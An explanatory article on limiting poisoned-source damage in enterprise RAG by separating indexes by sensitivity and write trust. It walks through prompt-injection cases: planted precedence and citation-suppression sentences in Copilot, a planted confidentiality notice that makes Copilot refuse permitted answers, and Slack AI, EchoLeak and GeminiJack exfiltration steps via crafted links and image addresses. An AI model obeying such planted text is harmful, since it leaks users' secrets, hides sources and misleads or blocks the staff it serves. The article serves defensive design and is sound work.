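# Separating Retrieval Indexes by Data Classification to Limit the Damage from Poisoned Sources in Enterprise RAG

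## Retrieval-augmented generation, poisoned sources and blast radius

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a store of documents when someone asks a question and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and used Wikipedia as the store. Companies use RAG to let staff ask questions about contracts, manuals and support records that were never in the model's training data.

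Lewis and colleagues liked this design partly because people can update the document store as the world changes without changing the model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker who manipulates the documents can also steer the answers without touching the model or the user's question.

The simplest design puts every document into one index, the structure that the system searches. That index holds press releases alongside merger plans, and text from strangers alongside text from the finance director. Splitting it into several indexes can limit the damage when one source is poisoned. How much that helps depends on how text gets from a document into an answer.

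### One question, from document to answer

The running example is a fictional manufacturer where one assistant answers questions for all staff from a single mixed index. A purchasing manager asks the assistant whether the firm could get longer payment terms from Norvik Castings, a supplier.

Before the manager typed anything, software had cut each document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (Medrano, Verma and Chhabra, 2026) describes a system at Dell Technologies that uses longer chunks of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The pipeline in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same size, overlaps neighbouring chunks by 50 tokens, and splits at paragraph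 breaks where it can. The system retrieves each chunk separately, so a single bad paragraph can reach the model without the rest of its page.

A separate model then turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. In the biomedical pipeline, each embedding had 1,536 numbers. The index stored the embeddings with the text of the chunks and labels such as each chunk's source document.

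When the manager's question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares it with the stored chunks. Lewis and colleagues score a chunk by the inner product of the two lists:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here q is the question's embedding, d is the chunk's, and n is the number of entries in each vector. The system keeps the k chunks with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10. Comparing the question with every chunk would be slow in a large index, so they used an approximate search.

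The Dell pipeline combines the embedding search with a keyword search, takes ten chunks, re-ranks them with a second model, and passes the top three to the language model. On 115 synthetic support questions, the right article was in the top three about 37% of the time and in the top ten about half the time. An attacker's chunk can take one of the three places in the prompt on the same terms as any other, because the score depends on how well a chunk matches the question and not on who wrote it.

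For the manager's question, the three top-ranked passages might be a clause from the Norvik contract, a paragraph of the firm's purchasing policy and an excerpt from a data sheet that Norvik supplied. The software puts all three into the prompt.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from documents

The prompt is all the text the model receives for one answer: the company's instructions, the question and the retrieved chunks. Lewis and colleagues joined the question and the retrieved text end to end. In today's chat models, labels mark which words come from the operator, the user or an outside document, and developers train the models to give each source a different level of authority. But the labels are part of the same sequence of tokens as the text they mark. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses in these applications to the lack of separate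 channels for data and instructions.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that style affects this representation more than the label does. Models represent text that reads like a user's request as a user's request, even when the label marks it as outside data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but are not a hard security boundary.

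### False facts and planted instructions

A poisoned source is a document or feed into which an attacker has put false statements or hidden instructions. The two work differently.

Suppose someone at Norvik edits the data sheet to say, falsely, that the company gives every customer seven days to pay and has never made an exception. The assistant retrieves the passage and wrongly tells the manager that longer terms are impossible, even though the model is working correctly.

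A planted instruction is meant to make the model do something other than its assigned task. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a guidance page from a software security non-profit, gives the example of a job applicant who hides white text on a white background in a CV, telling the model to ignore its instructions and recommend the candidate. When a recruiter later asks about the applicant's qualifications, the system retrieves the CV and the model follows the hidden instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, most work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

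NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's documents as indirect prompt injection, since both depend on controlling material that the model reads at run time. Defenders benefit from distinguishing false facts from planted instructions. An instruction works only if the model obeys it, so better training or a good detector can lower its success rate. A false statement contains no command to detect, and it works if the model simply uses the retrieved text, as RAG intends. Xu and colleagues also describe a move towards poisoned text that is fluent and fits the surrounding documents, which makes filters that look for oddities less effective.

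The difference between planted instructions and false facts also affects how long separate indexes are likely to stay useful. The *Lifecycle* survey describes research on stronger divisions inside the prompt, including typed regions and outside policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action. If one of these methods became reliable, it would make planted instructions much less of a problem but would not reduce the harm from false facts.

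Both kinds of poison differ from the poisoning of training data, which changes the model itself. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. With 250 such documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, every model learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100. This kind of backdoor is stored in the model's parameters, so it is present wherever the model is used, however the indexes are arranged. Poison in an index can affect the model's output only when a search retrieves it, and deleting the chunk keeps it out of later prompts.

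### How outsiders' text gets into an index

Getting text into a company's index rarely takes a break-in. The usual routes are ones that the company opened on purpose:

- A web crawler copies pages from suppliers, regulators, forums and news sites. Anyone who can publish on those sites can write to the index, and Greshake and colleagues note that attackers can use search-engine optimisation to promote their pages.
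- Email comes from anybody who knows an address. If the assistant indexes mailboxes, it indexes strangers' messages too.
- Customers write support tickets, often with attachments, and companies index old tickets because they hold good answers to recurring problems.
- Suppliers send data sheets, invoices and catalogues. The firm has no control over security at the supplier, and OWASP lists unverified data providers among the origins of poisoned data.
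- On many wikis and shared drives, any employee can edit most pages, including interns and contractors. OWASP lists insiders as well.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks by these routes on Bing's chat assistant, which was then in public use. Researchers have since studied how to attack the entry point much more than how to defend it. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues collected, 42 begin by poisoning the documents before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers work mainly at that stage. These counts don't show how often criminals use the method, but they do suggest that a company that wants to keep poison out altogether has little published work to draw on and should plan for some of it getting through.

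### The confused deputy

Norvik cannot open any of the firm's confidential files, but Norvik's text reaches the assistant, which can. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights tricks a privileged program into using its rights on their behalf.

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer entered the name of the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the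 billing records.

In Hardy's account, no single line of the code was wrong. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy preferred to fix this with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only where the customer's token allowed.

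*ConfusedPilot* (2024) applied the idea to RAG systems such as Microsoft's Copilot. In the example, the assistant reads the contract with the manager's authority, but a passage from Norvik influences what it does with the contents. Checking the manager's permissions does not help, because the manager is allowed to see everything in that prompt. No step in the pipeline checks the permissions of Norvik, which is not allowed to see everything in it.

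*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways in which the AI version of the confused deputy problem differs from Hardy's. The model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on wording, authority passes down a chain of people and programs, and the hostile request arrives as content inside a document or an email. The third difference seems the most serious for RAG. At Tymshare, the operating system at least received an explicit request to open a named file, which it could have refused.

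David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to reduce the impact of an attack and not to count on preventing it. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly to retrieval, the rule means that a prompt containing Norvik's data sheet should include nothing that Norvik isn't allowed to read. Few companies could work under that restriction, since it would exclude ordinary internal documents too, but they can use it as a standard for judging their designs.

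### Sensitivity, write trust and blast radius

Companies usually label documents by sensitivity, meaning how much harm disclosure would do, and four levels are common. Public text has been published or could be. Internal text is for any employee, and a leak would do limited harm. Confidential text, such as the Norvik contract, is for particular teams, and a leak would do serious harm. Restricted text, such as plans for an unannounced merger or a disciplinary file, is for a few named people.

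Write trust is how far the company trusts the people and systems that can write to a source. A sensitivity label doesn't indicate write trust. For example, a confidential mailbox may be full of text from strangers.

Blast radius is everything that one compromised source can affect. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term for an AI agent that an attacker has taken over and whose authority is broader than its task requires. For a poisoned source in a RAG system, two counts over a fixed period capture most of it:

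- Reach is the number of answers in whose prompt the poisoned text appears.
- Exposure is the number of those answers whose prompt also holds confidential or restricted text.

Suppose the assistant gives 20,000 answers in a month, the poisoned data sheet turns up in 150 of the prompts, and 40 of those also contain confidential or restricted chunks. The reach is 150 and the exposure, which can never exceed the reach, is 40. In the other 110 answers, a false statement can still mislead someone about castings, while in the 40 it can distort an answer on a sensitive matter. A planted instruction in those 40 prompts can also target the sensitive text beside it. Separate indexes mainly reduce exposure. Reach would fall by less because staff would still ask about Norvik's products.

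Both measures count opportunities for harm, and the poison may well have no effect on the model's output. The opportunities are still worth counting because an agent can reach the right decision after already doing something improper. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents in companies stay within their authorisation, describes an accounts-payable agent that opens a confidential record it should not have read, then finds that the recipient has failed verification and correctly refuses to pay. A check of only the final decision would pass the agent and miss the improper access.

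The fictional firm's mixed index holds one million chunks. The figures are illustrative and describe no real company.

| Class | Chunks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public or outside sources | 400,000 | 40% |
| Internal | 500,000 | 50% |
| Confidential | 90,000 | 9% |
| Restricted | 10,000 | 1% |

If the system filled each prompt with three chunks drawn at random, the chance of getting at least one from the first class and at least one confidential or restricted chunk would be 1 − 0.6³ − 0.9³ + 0.5³, or 18%. With ten chunks it would be about 65%. Actual retrieval favours chunks on the same topic, so the classes will appear together less often on some questions and much more often on others. Questions about a supplier are likely to be in the second group, because the firm's contract and the supplier's own paperwork cover the same topics.

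## How a mixed index lets one poisoned source reach confidential work

When an assistant searches confidential documents together with text from a supplier, a stranger or a junior employee, that text can do damage in three ways. It can push a reliable document out of the prompt or make the model ignore that document, carry instructions that make the model leak secrets from the same prompt, or make the assistant refuse to answer. Since 2024, researchers have demonstrated such attacks on assistants from Microsoft, Slack and Google. The attacks rely on the shared index at different stages, so splitting it would have stopped only some of them.

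### Displacing or overriding a sound document

The fictional manufacturer's assistant puts the three highest-scoring chunks into each prompt. Suppose that for the manager's question the contract clause scores 0.82, the purchasing policy 0.79 and Norvik's data sheet 0.74. Norvik then adds three paragraphs on payment terms, worded like the questions buyers ask, which score 0.86, 0.85 and 0.83. These paragraphs fill all three places, so the clause in which Norvik agreed to discuss longer terms never reaches the model.

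One document can displace another only if both are ranked in the same list. If suppliers' documents had their own index and results list, Norvik's paragraphs would be ranked only against other suppliers' text, and the contract clause would still rank first among the results from the firm's contracts.

Overriding happens later, in the prompt. The prompt contains both the sound document and the poisoned one, and a planted sentence makes the model rely on the poisoned one. This can happen even when the documents are ranked separately, as long as they end up in the same prompt. A system that searched two indexes and pasted the best results from each into one prompt would therefore prevent displacement but remain vulnerable to overriding.

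*ConfusedPilot*, a paper by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the security firm Symmetry Systems, tests overriding in Microsoft 365 Copilot using an invented company that sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional manager, writes a report in which sales have risen by 65%, 25% and 35% in three districts and the company plans to expand. Eve, a saleswoman on Alice's team who wants to damage the business, saves a fake report in which sales have fallen by the same percentages and the company is closing its regional operation. Bob, the sales director, then asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

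Eve's first attempt failed. Copilot gave Bob both accounts, with a link to each report and its author's name. Bob would probably notice that they contradicted each other and look into it. This is a point in favour of combining documents in one prompt, because an assistant that answered only from an index containing Eve's report but not Alice's would have given Bob the false figures with nothing to compare them to.

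Eve then added a sentence to the fake report claiming that it took precedence over all other documents. Copilot answered only from her report rather than Alice's, wherever in the report the sentence appeared. In another version, Eve also asked that nobody cite the document, supposedly for privacy reasons. Copilot gave the false account without citing a source, so Bob could not see who had written it.

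The answers printed in *ConfusedPilot* combine Alice's revenue figures with Eve's percentage falls. This could be a copying error, or the model may have blended the two reports while citing only one. The paper reports how long the attacks took to work but not how often they succeeded, so the experiment shows only that overriding was possible on a commercial product in 2024.

A detector such as Microsoft's Prompt Shield, which inspects retrieved documents, might catch Eve's sentence. The researchers expect such tools to miss some attacks and block some harmless text. False alarms could be a serious problem here, since genuine policies and contracts often state that they replace all earlier versions.

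### Making the assistant refuse

Eve can also stop Bob from getting an answer by adding a sentence to the fake report that marks it as confidential and forbids anyone to share it. When Bob asks about sales, Copilot replies that its security policy does not allow it to respond.

Copilot had also retrieved Alice's report, which Bob was allowed to read. The researchers attribute the refusal to the model treating everything in the prompt as confidential because one document contained a confidentiality notice. So refusal, like overriding, depends on both documents being in the same prompt. At the manufacturer, Norvik could add a false confidentiality notice to its data sheet and block answers to questions about its own contract. If the assistant answered contract questions using only the contracts index, the notice would affect only questions about Norvik's products.

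This attack exploits a safeguard, and an assistant that obeys confidentiality markings is probably more vulnerable to it than one that ignores them. When Copilot refuses to answer, Bob at least knows that something has gone wrong, which he doesn't when it gives him false figures. But the refusal doesn't identify the document that caused it, and he has to find the sales report by hand.

### How quickly poison works and how long it lasts

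The researchers also timed the attacks. They filled a SharePoint drive, Microsoft's shared storage for companies, with 100 to 500 genuine documents on a topic, then planted malicious ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. They asked Copilot the same question repeatedly and noted when the answer changed. These are the results for the smallest and largest collections.

| Attack | 1 planted, 100 genuine | 50 planted, 500 genuine |
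|---|---|---|
| Override other documents | 74 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Suppress the citation | 213 seconds | 687 seconds |
| Make Copilot refuse | 284 seconds | 712 seconds |
| Suppress the citation, with the override already working | 38 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Make Copilot refuse, with the override already working | 57 seconds | 138 seconds |

Larger collections generally took longer, which the researchers attributed to Copilot's indexing time. One planted document among a hundred changed the answer in little more than a minute, so a nightly scan would find it hours too late.

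Restricting what the attacker could read was a weak defence, delaying the override by only about four minutes. When Eve had access to only half of the 500 genuine documents, the override took 587 to 615 seconds, compared with 336 to 406 seconds before. The researchers do not explain why her reading rights affected the timing.

Poisoned text kept appearing in answers briefly after it was deleted, because Copilot searches an index that it updates at intervals. When the researchers removed false information from a file, it persisted for about 74 seconds in chat answers and about 39 seconds in documents Copilot wrote. When they deleted the whole file, the information persisted in chat for about 42 seconds, during which Copilot gave Bob a dead link as its source.

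Genuine information lasted longer, at about 183 seconds in chat after the researchers edited it out and 164 seconds after they deleted the file. If an employee shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws it before anyone opens it, Copilot may already have indexed the text and can still disclose it in an answer.

Three minutes is short, so on these figures cleaning the index itself looks fairly easy, but copies are harder to deal with. Suppose Bob, the sales director, puts Copilot's false sales figures into a planning paper and saves it. Copilot indexes the paper, Eve deletes her fake report, and the next person to ask gets the figures from Bob's paper. The researchers tested part of such a chain and found they could combine the override with the lingering of deleted text. If Bob's company had separate indexes and he filed his paper in the confidential one, he would carry Eve's figures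 across the boundary himself.

### Secrets and attackers' text in one prompt: Slack AI

To steal a secret, an attacker also needs a way to get it out of the company. Willison (2025), commenting on a later attack, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a channel to the outside. Removing any one of these stops the attack. Separate indexes are meant to keep private data away from malicious text, whereas most fixes that companies have publicly described address something else.

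Secrets often leak through web addresses. If the model puts a secret in the address of a link or image on the attacker's server, the user's browser sends the secret to that server when it opens the address.

In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor published PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace, both in public channels and in the private ones that the user belongs to. The attack had four steps:

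1. An employee stores an API key, a code that gives software access to another service, in a private channel that only they can read.
2. An attacker with an account in the same workspace creates a public channel with no other members. There they post a message about that key, with instructions to show a fake error and a link whose address includes the key.
3. The employee asks Slack AI for the key. The search finds both messages, since both are about the same key, and puts them into one prompt.
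4. Slack AI displays the error and the link. When the employee clicks, the key goes to the attacker's server.

The attacker never saw the key or entered the private channel. Step 3 depends on searching public and private messages together, and without the public post, Slack AI would simply have given the employee the key. Tracing the attack would have been difficult because Slack AI cited only the private channel and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results.

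In a related demonstration that did not require a secret, another planted post made Slack AI add a link to a phishing page when an employee asked for a summary of their manager's messages. Separating public and private channels would not reliably have prevented this, since managers also write in public channels.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. After several days of questions, Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient, because letting every member of a workspace search its public channels was "intended behavior". Slack was right about permissions, since the employee was allowed to read both messages. But its reply addressed only who could read the attacker's post, and the attack worked by using that post to change an answer about something private. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, concluded that Slack did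 not yet understand the problem. PromptArmor was more forgiving and noted that this kind of attack was new to the industry.

PromptArmor publicly disclosed the flaw on 20 August, and Slack announced a patch the next day. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack did not directly confirm that the patch was for the same flaw, although its advisory mentioned a researcher's blog post of 20 August. Its parent company, Salesforce, said that the attack required an account in the workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Salesforce did not say in its statement which step of the attack the patch blocked.

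Attackers may no longer have needed a Slack account after 14 August, when Slack AI began using uploaded files as well as messages. PromptArmor had finished testing by then, but thought it highly likely that an outsider could now attack through a PDF that an employee downloaded and shared in Slack. Administrators could turn off the use of files.

### EchoLeak

The attacker in the Slack case needed an account and a click. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711, required neither. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the security research group Aim Labs found it. In general terms, the attack ran as follows:

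1. An outsider sends an employee an email. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's detector lets them through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox together with internal files and chats, and retrieves the email.
3. Following the email, the model picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writes it into the address of an image.
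4. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but the filter does not recognise an alternative way of writing them.
5. The browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service will fetch an outside address on request, and so it passes the secret to the attacker.

The email also stopped Copilot from naming it as a source. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary workplace subjects, such as leave and staff onboarding. Each chunk could match a different set of questions, so an attacker could increase the email's reach by covering more subjects.

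Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It begins at step 2, when one search covers both outsiders' email and internal documents. But the attacker could take anything in the prompt, including earlier parts of the conversation. An employee might discuss a merger in the morning and ask about holiday rules in the same chat that afternoon. If the second question retrieved the attacker's email, details of the merger could leak even though no single search had returned both. Separating the indexes would not prevent this unless the system also kept the first answer out of the second prompt.

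INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the vulnerability's severity as 9.3 out of 10, or critical, in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, or high, as recorded in Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality and an attack that stays within one security scope. The scope judgment is debatable because the attack starts with a stranger's email and reaches internal files.

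Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and found no affected customers. Ravia believes no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs had a commercial reason to stress that point because it was selling its own protective product. But customers could not repair Microsoft's link filter or its list of approved sites.

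Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, examined which defences would have stopped which step of the attack. They write that Microsoft's recent changes strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, which targets the channel for sending data out. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, which is closer to separating the indexes.

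They would go further, dividing retrieval into tiers of trust and answering each question from a single tier, with internal sources as the default. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if email from unknown senders never contributes to answers about internal projects. This is the most direct support for separation in the literature on these incidents, but they argue from public documents and ran no experiments. They are also less confident in their own table of defences, which lists internal-only retrieval as stopping the scope violation but failing against the final leak, without explaining why.

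### GeminiJack and two cases from 2026

In June 2025 the firm Noma Security found a similar weakness in Google's Gemini Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's email, calendars and documents. *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) reproduces Noma's description. An attacker hides instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. When an employee searches for something routine, such as budget plans, Gemini retrieves the attacker's text. It then searches every connected source for words the attacker chose, such as "acquisition", and puts what it finds into an image address.

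Those extra searches make GeminiJack harder to contain with separate indexes. With Slack AI and EchoLeak, the secret had to be in the prompt already, but Gemini retrieved it by following the attacker's instructions. If the manufacturer kept its merger plans in a separate index but let the same assistant query that index midway through an answer, Norvik's data sheet could trigger the query. The protection therefore depends on which sources the assistant can search after it has read untrusted text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma as saying that companies chose the sources in advance, and Gemini then had access to all of them for every question.

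Paganini also repeats the warning that a single injection could extract years of email. That seems exaggerated for one request, since web servers commonly reject URLs longer than several thousand characters. But a planted document retrieved in many searches could still leak a lot over time.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google responded by fully separating Vertex AI Search, a related search product, from Gemini Enterprise, so that the two no longer share the same model-driven processes. This change does not separate outsiders' documents from a company's own. Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google had not disclosed how the fix worked, and that Noma did not know whether it involved cleaning the content, changing how the system reads it or restructuring retrieval. GeminiJack therefore can't count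 as evidence that separate indexes solved the problem. There is also no known victim. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), classes the flaw as a hazard because Google fixed it before any harm occurred.

Early in 2026, Miggo Security demonstrated a variant that used only a calendar. Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites* describes an invitation whose hidden instructions made Gemini create a new meeting and copy private calendar data into it, while telling the user that the time slot was free. The data left through an ordinary calendar function, so the link filters and image rules that matter for EchoLeak would not have stopped it.

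SearchLeak, which Varonis Threat Labs disclosed in June 2026, looks similar from the victim's side. One click on a genuine Microsoft address could have exposed emails, calendar entries and indexed files through Copilot's search, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The Next Web explains that the attack came through the crafted link itself and involved no poisoned document. Sorting documents by author would therefore not have stopped it, and smaller indexes could at most have limited what one search collected.

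### What permissions and separate indexes would have changed

As in the Norvik example, stricter permission checks would not have stopped the Slack, EchoLeak and GeminiJack attacks, or Eve's overriding of Alice's report, because the user was allowed to read everything the assistant used. The withdrawn file in *ConfusedPilot* is an exception, because the index lagged behind the permissions and faster updates would have helped.

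Limiting who can write to a source is more promising for some sources than for others. A company could review new public Slack channels or restrict who saves files in the sales folder, but it can't do much about who sends it email.

None of these researchers repeated their attack on a system with separate indexes, so the table below is a judgement based on how the attacks worked. It shows which boundary would have been needed in each case, and whether a company that sorted its documents only by sensitivity would have drawn it.

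| Case | Boundary needed | Would sensitivity labels draw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, stolen key | Public channels apart from private ones | Yes |
| EchoLeak | Outsiders' email apart from internal mail and files | Unlikely, if the whole mailbox counts as confidential |
| GeminiJack | Outsiders' text apart from internal sources, with no further searches across the boundary | Unlikely, for the same reason |
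| *ConfusedPilot*, override and refusal | Approved reports apart from files that any employee can save | No, since both sales reports are internal |
| Miggo's calendar invitation | Outsiders' invitations apart from the user's own meetings | No, since both are in one calendar |
| SearchLeak | None that would keep the attack out | No |

Even where the right boundary exists, enforcing it can block useful answers. An employee who asks Copilot whether a customer's latest email is consistent with a confidential contract needs it to read both. Mailboxes and calendars are the hardest sources to divide, because messages from strangers and colleagues arrive in the same place and often in the same thread. A company that wanted to stop EchoLeak by separation would have to sort individual messages by sender and decide where to put a colleague's reply that quotes a stranger's email in full.

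## Classifying sources by sensitivity and by who can write to them

If a colleague replies to a stranger's email and quotes it in full, the reply is as confidential as the colleague's own words but no more trustworthy than the stranger's. Labels that run from public to restricted can record how confidential the reply is, but not that a stranger wrote half of it. A company dividing up its indexes needs two sets of rules, one to stop secrets getting out and one to stop bad information getting in. Researchers working for the US military produced both in the 1970s, when they met the same problem.

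### Bell-LaPadula: protecting secrets

The Bell-LaPadula model, which dates from *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), assigns a level of secrecy to every document and every running program. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reduces it to two rules:

- A program may read a document only if the program's level is at least as high as the document's.
- A program may write to a document only if the program's level is no higher than the document's.

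Information can therefore move up the scale but not down. The write rule applies to programs, not to people. Sandhu assumes that people with a clearance won't put secrets into a public memo, but a program may contain a Trojan horse, a hidden function that serves somebody else. In Sandhu's example, Harry gives Dick a text editor that works but also copies a confidential file to where Harry can read it. A language model that follows planted instructions behaves much like Harry's editor, except that Norvik can plant the instructions in a data sheet without supplying any software.

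In retrieval, the read rule is the usual permission check, which lets the purchasing manager's assistant search both Norvik's data sheet and the contracts. By design, the security model allows information to flow from low levels to high ones, and poisoned text can flow the same way.

The write rule is more useful against leaks. In EchoLeak, an image address carried the secret out, which amounted to writing confidential text to a public place. A system that enforced the rule on all of the assistant's output would have blocked the request for the image.

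### Biba: protecting documents from bad information

Kenneth Biba, of the research organisation MITRE, turned the rules round. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, so it can't be secret. But military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. No single level can meet both requirements. Biba's strict policy therefore uses a separate scale of integrity, which corresponds roughly to write trust:

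- A program may read a document only if the document's integrity is at least as high as the program's.
- A program may write to a document only if the document's integrity is no higher than the program's.

In retrieval, the program's level can represent how reliable the answer has to be. If the manager asks about payment terms at the level of approved contracts, the search leaves out Norvik's data sheet, so nothing in the sheet can affect the answer. But the assistant also can't compare the contract with the data sheet in that answer.

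Biba also described two looser policies. Under one, the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity falls to that of the least reliable document it has read, and it can then change only documents at or below that level. The rule David C relays about dropping a model's privileges is similar. Biba thought the low-water mark policy worked badly in practice, because a program could lose access to documents it needed and recover only by starting again.

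The ring policy also lets a program read anything, but the program's level stays fixed and it must check what it reads. An assistant with a mixed index works similarly, but the language model that has to do the checking can't reliably distinguish instructions from documents.

### Why one label cannot do both jobs

If a company used one label for both confidentiality and reliability, treating its most confidential documents as its most reliable, a program could read only documents at its own level. Sandhu shows that this follows from combining Bell-LaPadula, which requires the program's level to be at least as high as the document's, with Biba, which requires it to be no higher. An employee who asked a question at the confidential level would get no public or internal documents, including the holiday calendar.

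With independent labels for sensitivity and trust, both sets of rules can apply. This is what they allow when each label has two values:

| Level at which the assistant runs | What it may retrieve | Where it may save the answer |
|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity, high trust | Trusted documents, sensitive or not | Among sensitive documents, trusted or not |
| High sensitivity, low trust | Everything | Only among sensitive, untrusted documents |
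| Low sensitivity, high trust | Only trusted documents that are not sensitive | Anywhere |
| Low sensitivity, low trust | Documents that are not sensitive, trusted or not | Among untrusted documents, sensitive or not |

The rules allow an assistant that runs at high sensitivity and low trust to put a merger plan and a stranger's email in the same prompt, because they restrict where the output can go. A designer who allows such prompts therefore has to close every route from the assistant to the outside, and Sandhu warns that some routes are very hard to close. For example, one program can signal to another by varying how much memory it uses. The rules also don't protect an executive who reads a false answer on the screen and believes it. Running the assistant at high trust avoids both problems by keeping the email out of the prompt.

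### Where common sources belong

Here is the same division applied to documents that the fictional manufacturer might hold:

| | Trusted: a few known people can change it | Untrusted: outsiders or many employees can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Public or internal** | A published safety manual that one team maintains | Norvik's data sheet |
| **Confidential or restricted** | The signed Norvik contract | An outsider's email in an executive's mailbox |

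Sorting by confidentiality alone can backfire, as it would with the executive's mailbox. The firm would label the whole mailbox restricted and index it with the merger plans. A stranger's email would then be ranked against the firm's 10,000 restricted chunks instead of all one million. Most of the prompts it reached would also contain restricted text, so its exposure would be nearly as high as its reach. Its reach would probably fall, because fewer people can search that index, but the answers it still affected would concern the firm's most sensitive business.

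Two levels of trust are too few for most companies. Keeping Eve's fake sales report apart from Alice's genuine one in *ConfusedPilot*, for example, takes at least three:

- **Reviewed:** a named owner approves every change.
- **Staff:** any employee, or a large group of them, can edit the source.
- **Outside:** people who don't work for the company can put text into it.

With four levels of sensitivity, that makes 12 combinations, but a company is unlikely to need 12 indexes. Sandhu describes a scheme based on military practice that used only 21 of its 1,024 possible labels, and a design for business computing that used 9 of 192.

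### What the official schemes record

The US government's standard for rating information is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. Federal agencies must use it, and NIST suggests that private firms running critical infrastructure consider it too. Agencies rate the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high.

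The integrity rating reflects how much harm a bad change would do, since NIST defines a loss of integrity as the unauthorised modification or destruction of information. It doesn't record who can make such a change, so it doesn't measure write trust. Biba's levels for documents also reflect the damage that sabotage would cause. That is enough in Biba's system because the computer stops less trusted programs from writing to important documents. But in a company, the whole sales department can have permission to edit a price list that is vital to the business.

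Both facts are worth recording because a source can need more trust (its integrity rating) than it has (its write trust). For example, a supplier's notice of new bank details has a high integrity rating but very low write trust, so someone should confirm it through another channel before the firm pays. FIPS 199 lets agencies add their own labels, so an agency could add write trust without departing from the standard.

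A more recent NIST draft, *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), comes closer. It recommends several independent labels for each document, including one for its source, with values such as "internally created", "licensed data" and "acquired data". The source label would separate Norvik's data sheet from the firm's own documents, but not Eve's report from Alice's, since both are internally created.

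### A labelling procedure

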